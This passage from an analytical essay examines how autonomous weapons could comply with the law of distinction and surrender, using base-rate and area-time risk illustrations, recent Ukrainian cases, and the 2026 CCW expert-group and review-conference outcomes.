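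Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) that nobody has a definition of a civilian that programmers can turn into a recognition algorithm. She observes that the Protocol essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants. For wars without uniforms, Wood proposes treating everyone as a civilian until they do something violent. A weapon would then need to recognise an attack but not a civilian. It would miss a lookout directing mortar fire by mobile phone, who looks like anyone else making a call, but that error would spare a fighter instead of killing a bystander.

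Heller discusses a harder scene, devised by Human Rights Watch, in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. If the guns are visibly toys, the children fail the first test, because a toy cannot cause the required harm. Heller thinks a good weapon detector could tell that the guns are toys at least as well as a soldier could.

If the toys look exactly like real rifles, the children's behaviour seems to meet the first two tests, since rifle fire would directly harm the soldier. It fails the third because a game has no connection with the war, but an observer has to realise that it is a game. If the mother shouts "put your toys down", a machine that understands her language may do better than a foreign soldier. If she shouts only the children's names, the remaining evidence is her expression and how the children are moving. Heller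 accepts that a person would interpret these better.

A weapon that held its fire until someone shot first would spare the children, even if it could not recognise that they were playing. But if the weapon were protecting a soldier and the guns were real, the first shot might kill the soldier.

### When fighters are rare

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it labels "combatant" if it examines many civilians and few fighters. In an invented example, a weapon flies over a district of 100,000 people and labels each of them "combatant" or "civilian". It is correct for 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians.

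| Fighters among 100,000 people | Fighters labelled "combatant" | Civilians labelled "combatant" | Share of "combatant" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 91% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, it finds nearly all the fighters but also mislabels 1% of the 99,900 civilians as combatants, which is 999 people. For only 1% of its "combatant" labels to be wrong in that row, it could mislabel no more than about one civilian in 100,000.

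Heller mentions a commercial product that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Suppose this meant that it correctly classified 95% of both armed and unarmed people. In a place where one person in a hundred carried a weapon, about 84% of the people it identified as armed would be unarmed.

An army would not normally use an autonomous weapon to classify everyone in a town. In a trench where nearly everyone is a soldier, most "combatant" labels will be right even with a mediocre classifier. The accuracy of human judgements also depends on the proportion of combatants present, although a soldier at a checkpoint can question someone before deciding. A machine can look again, but that helps little if it keeps classifying the same broom as a rifle.

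When surrenders are rare, most of a detector's errors spare soldiers who are not surrendering. If one enemy soldier in a thousand is surrendering, a detector that is 99% accurate will wrongly spare about ten soldiers for every genuine surrender it finds. These errors may frustrate a commander, but they do not kill anyone who should have been protected.

### What distinction requires of a weapon

Wood thinks the law places the duty of distinction on the people who attack, so critics ask the wrong question when they ask whether autonomous weapons can comply with it. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. A particular use of a weapon can be unlawful without every use of it being unlawful.

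Wood illustrates this with a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and the target is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably but weapons less well. The attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the attacker may use the drone and normally must, since the law requires the less harmful of two feasible means.

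One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone aims at her. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and does not choose anyone. The attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, knowing that some civilians will die.

If those are the only two options, Wood is right that the cleaner has little reason to prefer the bomb. But he assumes that the attacker knows roughly how many civilians the drone will mistake for soldiers. In an open environment, that number depends on who is present and what they are carrying. Tests on soldiers and cleaners may not show how the drone will respond to a plumber carrying a pipe. The comparison could also change if soldiers could enter the building and recognise the mop.

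Wood's position is compatible with the base-rate calculation. He holds that some weapons are unsuitable for some places, and the drone would be a poor choice for patrolling a market with few fighters in it. His argument counts against a ban based on distinction alone, but only testing in similar conditions can show a commander whether a weapon suits a particular place.

### Human error and bias

Heller returns to the example of the children with realistic guns, but now the boys are 15 and the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a close friend die. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire before thinking. Although he is able to understand people, he may fail to do so when frightened.

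Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, collect evidence of human errors in identifying targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles that the United States lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and stress impair performance. Gunners expect to see the enemy, which makes them more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too.

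Trabucco and Heller consider a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. A soldier has to recognise that the women are wearing ordinary clothes with no fighters' emblem, and that they are cutting grass with sickles. Expecting an enemy and carrying a rifle both make him more likely to see weapons.

The figures do not give an error rate for soldiers, because they do not include how many vehicles American gunners identified correctly. The 27 vehicles were 77% of American losses partly because Iraqi forces destroyed so few. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody can yet say conclusively whether soldiers or machines would do better in the scene with the sickles. They want researchers to compare the two on each mental task that the law requires. Their evidence is a good reason not to measure machines against an ideal soldier, but a machine that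 does not panic could still mistake a sickle for a rifle.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have repeatedly surrendered to Ukrainian machines, and in the best-described cases a person was controlling the machine. B1 TV's *Războiul viitorului. Doi soldați ruși s-au predat unor roboți ucraineni*, relaying CNN, describes two soldiers who raised their hands to drones and ground robots in summer 2025. The operator was kilometres from the front. A Ukrainian commander called the episode the first capture of a position by machines alone, a claim that is hard to verify.

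*Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) reports that in January 2026 DevDroid published a video of three soldiers surrendering to one of its robots near Pokrovsk. The men left a shelter with their hands up, took off their equipment and lay down. One was bleeding. The robot had a machine gun and software that helped find targets, but it was designed to be controlled by a remote operator. Nobody has independently verified the video, and Fedorishin suspects that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby.

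Ukraine has since claimed a much larger success, forcing 250 Russian soldiers to surrender. Its forces used robots dropped behind enemy lines and armoured vehicles packed with explosives, according to *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026). *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) reports that the robots were remotely controlled.

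These cases show that people can recognise a surrender through a camera, even when one of the men is wounded. They are not evidence that software can do so. They also do not show how often operators miss a surrender, because armies and manufacturers have a strong incentive to publish the successes.

The operators in effect provide Sparrow's first remedy, human permission, but only while the radio link works. Jamming gives armies a reason to build weapons that can operate without that link. If armies used such weapons, a Russian soldier who had learnt from Ukraine's video to raise his hands to a drone could not know whether anyone was watching.

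## Limits of place and time on autonomous weapons

An army that cannot trust an autonomous weapon to recognise civilians or surrendering soldiers can still limit where, when and against what the weapon may act. A bounded zone is an area, often with a time limit, outside which the weapon may not attack. It serves much the same purpose as a separate lane for driverless vehicles but, unlike a fence beside a track, a boundary in the weapon's software does not keep people out.

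### Undersea warfare and the CAPTOR mine

Sparrow considers remedies for weapons that recognise surrender badly, and he thinks the most promising is to confine those weapons to particular settings. Undersea warfare suits this approach well. There is hardly anything civilian that a weapon could mistake for an enemy submarine, and every ship has its own acoustic profile. A submarine's crew can surrender by underwater telephone, or by surfacing, flying a white flag and coming out on deck.

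Sparrow's example is the CAPTOR, an American mine that contains a torpedo. Its designers meant it to attack only submerged enemy submarines, so a crew that surfaced to surrender would no longer be a target, even though the mine could not detect a white flag. But because the mine uses depth as a proxy for surrender, a crew that surrendered by underwater telephone, or whose damaged submarine could not surface, would remain a target.

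Such cases must be rare, so the mine shows how a limit can replace most of the recognition a weapon would otherwise need. It is a poor model for fighting on land, where soldiers who surrender usually stay where they are. Sparrow accepts that confining weapons to suitable settings would considerably reduce the kinds of warfare in which armies could use them.

### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow also considers how much a weapon can do between its release and its strike. A weapon on a "tight leash" travels fast or only a short way, and chooses among a few targets that someone is observing at launch. That person can check for signs of surrender, so the weapon does not need to detect them. Even an ordinary heavy torpedo may run for about 40 minutes when fired at maximum range. If the target ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow regards its destruction as a tragedy but not a war crime.

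A weapon on a "long leash" may search or wait for a long time and attack targets that nobody singled out. Sparrow imagines an unmanned submarine sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Whoever launches it has little idea whether a particular ship will have surrendered by the time the submarine finds it.

The risk also grows with the number of ships that match the weapon's criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that each ship has a 0.5% chance of having surrendered before the weapon reaches it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has surrendered is then 1.5% with three ships and 39% with 100.

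Sparrow offers two objections to a commander who replies that he accepts responsibility in both cases and only has to keep the risk reasonably low. First, if an attacker owes precautions to each person whose life is at stake, a low average risk is not enough, because nobody has checked whether this particular person has surrendered. Second, the law forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and a weapon that fails to recognize surrenders may leave soldiers no way to give themselves up. This second objection depends on whether armies must protect the opportunity to surrender or only avoid deliberately denying it.

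The law on mines offers some support to both sides. A 1907 convention prohibits free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour, an early example of a time limit on a weapon that nobody controls. But anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines remain lawful, although they cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow says he is still undecided about autonomous weapons with wide limits of place and time.

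### Three kinds of control

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, start from a feature that all autonomous weapons share. Something in the surroundings triggers the attack, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. They propose three kinds of control to compensate:

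- Limits on how the army uses the weapon, such as its targets, tasks, area and running time, along with a way to switch it off.
- Limits on the surroundings, which means using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
- Human supervision, so that somebody can watch the weapon and intervene.

Limits on use may be enough when the targets are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and the situation is unlikely to change during the operation. They are not enough for a bridge, which is a lawful target only while destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues think most combat is too changeable for limits on use alone, so supervision is also needed in all but the most static and predictable settings. But supervisors face the same monitoring problem that Patriot crews had, and they need a communications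 link, which jamming can cut.

The experts whom SIPRI and the ICRC consulted disagreed about how long such controls would be necessary. Some saw them as a response to current technical weaknesses that engineers may overcome. Others held that the law requires people to judge each context, however capable the weapon becomes. Both groups accepted all three kinds of control as a minimum.

There is also dispute over when an attack begins, which matters because several of the attacker's legal duties apply to an "attack". On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins when the weapon is activated, because anyone in the area who matches the target profile is in danger from then on. On their view, a weapon that patrols for a week would be carrying out a week-long attack, and the commander's assumptions about who is in the area would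 have to stay true all week.

### How risk grows with area and time

An invented example shows how quickly such assumptions can fail. Suppose that a zone contains no civilians when the weapon starts, and that protected people enter independently at an average rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. Over *t* hours in a zone of *A* square kilometres, the expected number of entries is 0.02*At*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.02*At*</sup>.

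| Area (square kilometres) | Duration | Expected entries | Chance of at least one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 0.04 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 hours | 0.48 | 38% |
| 4 | 24 hours | 1.92 | 85% |
| 40 | 30 minutes | 0.40 | 33% |

Area and time have the same effect in this formula, so 40 square kilometres for half an hour is as risky as 4 square kilometres for five hours. To keep the chance of an entry into the smaller zone to 1%, the army would have to switch the weapon off after about seven and a half minutes.

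If the weapon recognised and spared nine out of ten people who entered the zone, and attacked the rest, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in 24 hours would be about 17%. Better recognition therefore allows a larger zone or a longer operation at the same risk, and a weapon with poor recognition needs tight limits.

The assumption that people enter independently is often wrong in war, because people flee in families and leave towns in convoys. If the same average number of people entered in groups of five, the chance of any entry in 24 hours would fall from 85% to 32%, but each entry would put five people in danger at once.

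Fighting also changes the rate at which people enter the zone. If shelling or an evacuation order sent people through at 50 times the usual rate, the chance of at least one entry in half an hour would rise from 4% to 86%, slightly higher than the chance over a whole quiet day. A commander could not foresee this from an average measured in quiet weeks, and the weapon's own attacks might make people run.

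The formula also leaves out soldiers who become legally protected while inside the zone. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender there was a lawful target when the operation began. The boundary does not protect him, and a time limit does so only if it expires before the weapon strikes him.

### A guarded border in Korea

The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is about as close to a closed zone as a land border gets. The 1953 armistice created the strip, which is roughly 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide. Fences and minefields keep most people out, and those who live nearby know where it begins.

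Even so, farming families live in the zone, in Daeseong-dong, a village on the southern side. A village stays in one place, so an army could exclude it from a weapon's area, much as Waymo removed railway crossings from its cars' routes. Farmers working in the surrounding fields would be harder to exclude.

An army cannot know in advance where defectors will cross a border. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him. A weapon that attacked anyone in uniform coming from the north would have shot at him too. He could not have announced his plan without being caught, and turning back would have been no safer than going on. When there is no open fighting, a lone person crossing such a border may well be defecting or lost, so even if most people are kept out of a zone, a large share of the few who enter may be people who should not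 be shot.

South Korea developed armed sentry guns for its border with North Korea, but accounts differ on whether they could fire without a person's approval. If they always needed approval, their record would be weak evidence of how an autonomous weapon would treat a defector.

### The front line at Kherson

Civilians are much more exposed in Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the Dnipro river with Russian forces on the opposite bank. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder by attacking civilians there with small drones. The drones struck people on foot and in vehicles, including ambulances. Telegram channels published videos of the attacks, along with threats telling residents to leave.

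Many people left, but moving away from a front line is hardest for those who are old, ill or poor, or who care for someone who cannot travel. Ambulance crews and people delivering food have to keep going in. Leaving can also be dangerous, because drones can attack the roads out.

People flew these drones remotely and could see their victims on a screen, so the attacks were not failures of machine perception and are not evidence that autonomous weapons would do worse. Software that reliably spared civilians would do much better than an operator who intends to kill them. But an army that released autonomous weapons with poor recognition over the same streets, assuming everyone had been told to leave, would endanger the same people without intending to.

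It is often uncertain how much autonomy the weapons elsewhere on the front have. Rabechault and Zamora, in *'A moral red line'*, report analysts' observations that Russia has used autonomous weapons in Ukraine, although such weapons are not yet widely used. The Turkish news outlet Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

A drone operates under tight limits if an operator picks out a truck and software steers only the last stretch after jamming cuts the link. A drone that searches a strip of land for anything resembling a truck has looser limits, even though the two can differ by only a few seconds of flight. The second drone would put an aid worker's van at much greater risk, unless the first drone's operator also mistook the van for a target.

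### Warnings and civilian protection

Civilians who stay in a zone after it is declared closed are still protected from attack, because staying at home after a warning is not taking a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. After giving a warning, the attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that each target is military.

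If an army has warned civilians to leave a strip of land, cleared it and watched it for a month, someone moving there at night is more likely to be a soldier than before. A warning that persuades most people to leave can also reduce the expected civilian harm, which matters for proportionality. But presence in the zone becomes less reliable evidence as people return to feed animals or look for relatives. It is weakest for those who could not leave, because their presence has nothing to do with fighting. A weapon that treats presence in the zone as proof of hostility reverses the legal rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

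### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

States have discussed whether to write such limits into international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons had reached some agreement by 2023. In its report that year, the group said states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

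The member states then asked the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

A later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), says that those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage if recognition fails, because a weapon that may attack only twice cannot attack a third car by mistake. The clause gives no figures for these limits. A single figure for area or duration would make little sense, because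 the risks in 4 square kilometres of open sea are very different from those in the same area of suburb.

The group adopted its final report, dated 4 September 2026, and the Dutch chair presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the agreed elements require control and human judgement, specify how people exercise them, and require that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. His summary does not mention limits on area or duration.

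Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list those limits among the provisions that negotiators removed, so some version of them may have survived. But states changed much of the text in the last hours, so the December draft is not reliable evidence of what they accepted. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others had the text weakened. It no longer mentions predictability, reliability or ethical considerations, and it covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Losing the references to predictability and reliability matters particularly for bounded zones, because a zone protects the people outside it only if the weapon reliably stays inside.

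### A zone does not take a weapon out of the definition

The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. According to a separate United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the group understood "specific group of targets" in this definition to mean targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A system still falls under the definition if the attackers name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack.

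This is close to Sparrow's two leashes. A weapon sent against a column that someone has just observed may fall outside the definition, but one sent to find any armoured vehicle in a given area falls inside it, however small the area. Limiting the area is therefore a way to control an autonomous weapon, but it does not exempt the weapon from the rules.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds the definition unclear about where a weapon ends. Earlier drafts required a functionally integrated system, but the final wording requires only that the components operate together. A distant sensor might therefore count as part of a weapon because it can supply target data, and might need its own legal review. This also complicates limits of place, because a boundary restricts where the weapon strikes but not where its information comes from. An error by a sensor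 50 kilometres away can still kill someone inside the zone.

States also disagreed about what the consensus text requires. Turkey told the group that "must" reflects only each state's existing obligations, and that references to control do not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It would accept the elements as a technical reference but not as a step towards a binding instrument.

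### The review conference of November 2026

Before the convention's November review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus.

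The conference instead gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed by Yeni Şafak, the group will "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Anews reports that the group will advise in 2028 on whether to make the instrument binding, for example as a new protocol to the convention.

Russia had argued at the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons, that there is no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The US formula is "appropriate levels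 of human judgement".

These states are right that the rules of distinction and proportionality already apply inside any zone. But those rules do not specify how large a zone may be or how long a weapon may operate there, so each army can decide for itself. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. It also argued that, after ten years of discussion, another mandate only to hold more talks would not settle the remaining disputes.

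The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate, according to a second report by Anews. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. A ban on targeting people would make bounded zones safer, because a refugee on foot would no longer match any weapon's target profile. A family in a car might still match a profile intended for military vehicles, so limits on area and time would remain necessary.

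Supporters of a treaty could also go through the United Nations General Assembly, which can start negotiations by a vote, so a few opponents could not block them there. In October, 163 states in an Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia would be unlikely to do so.
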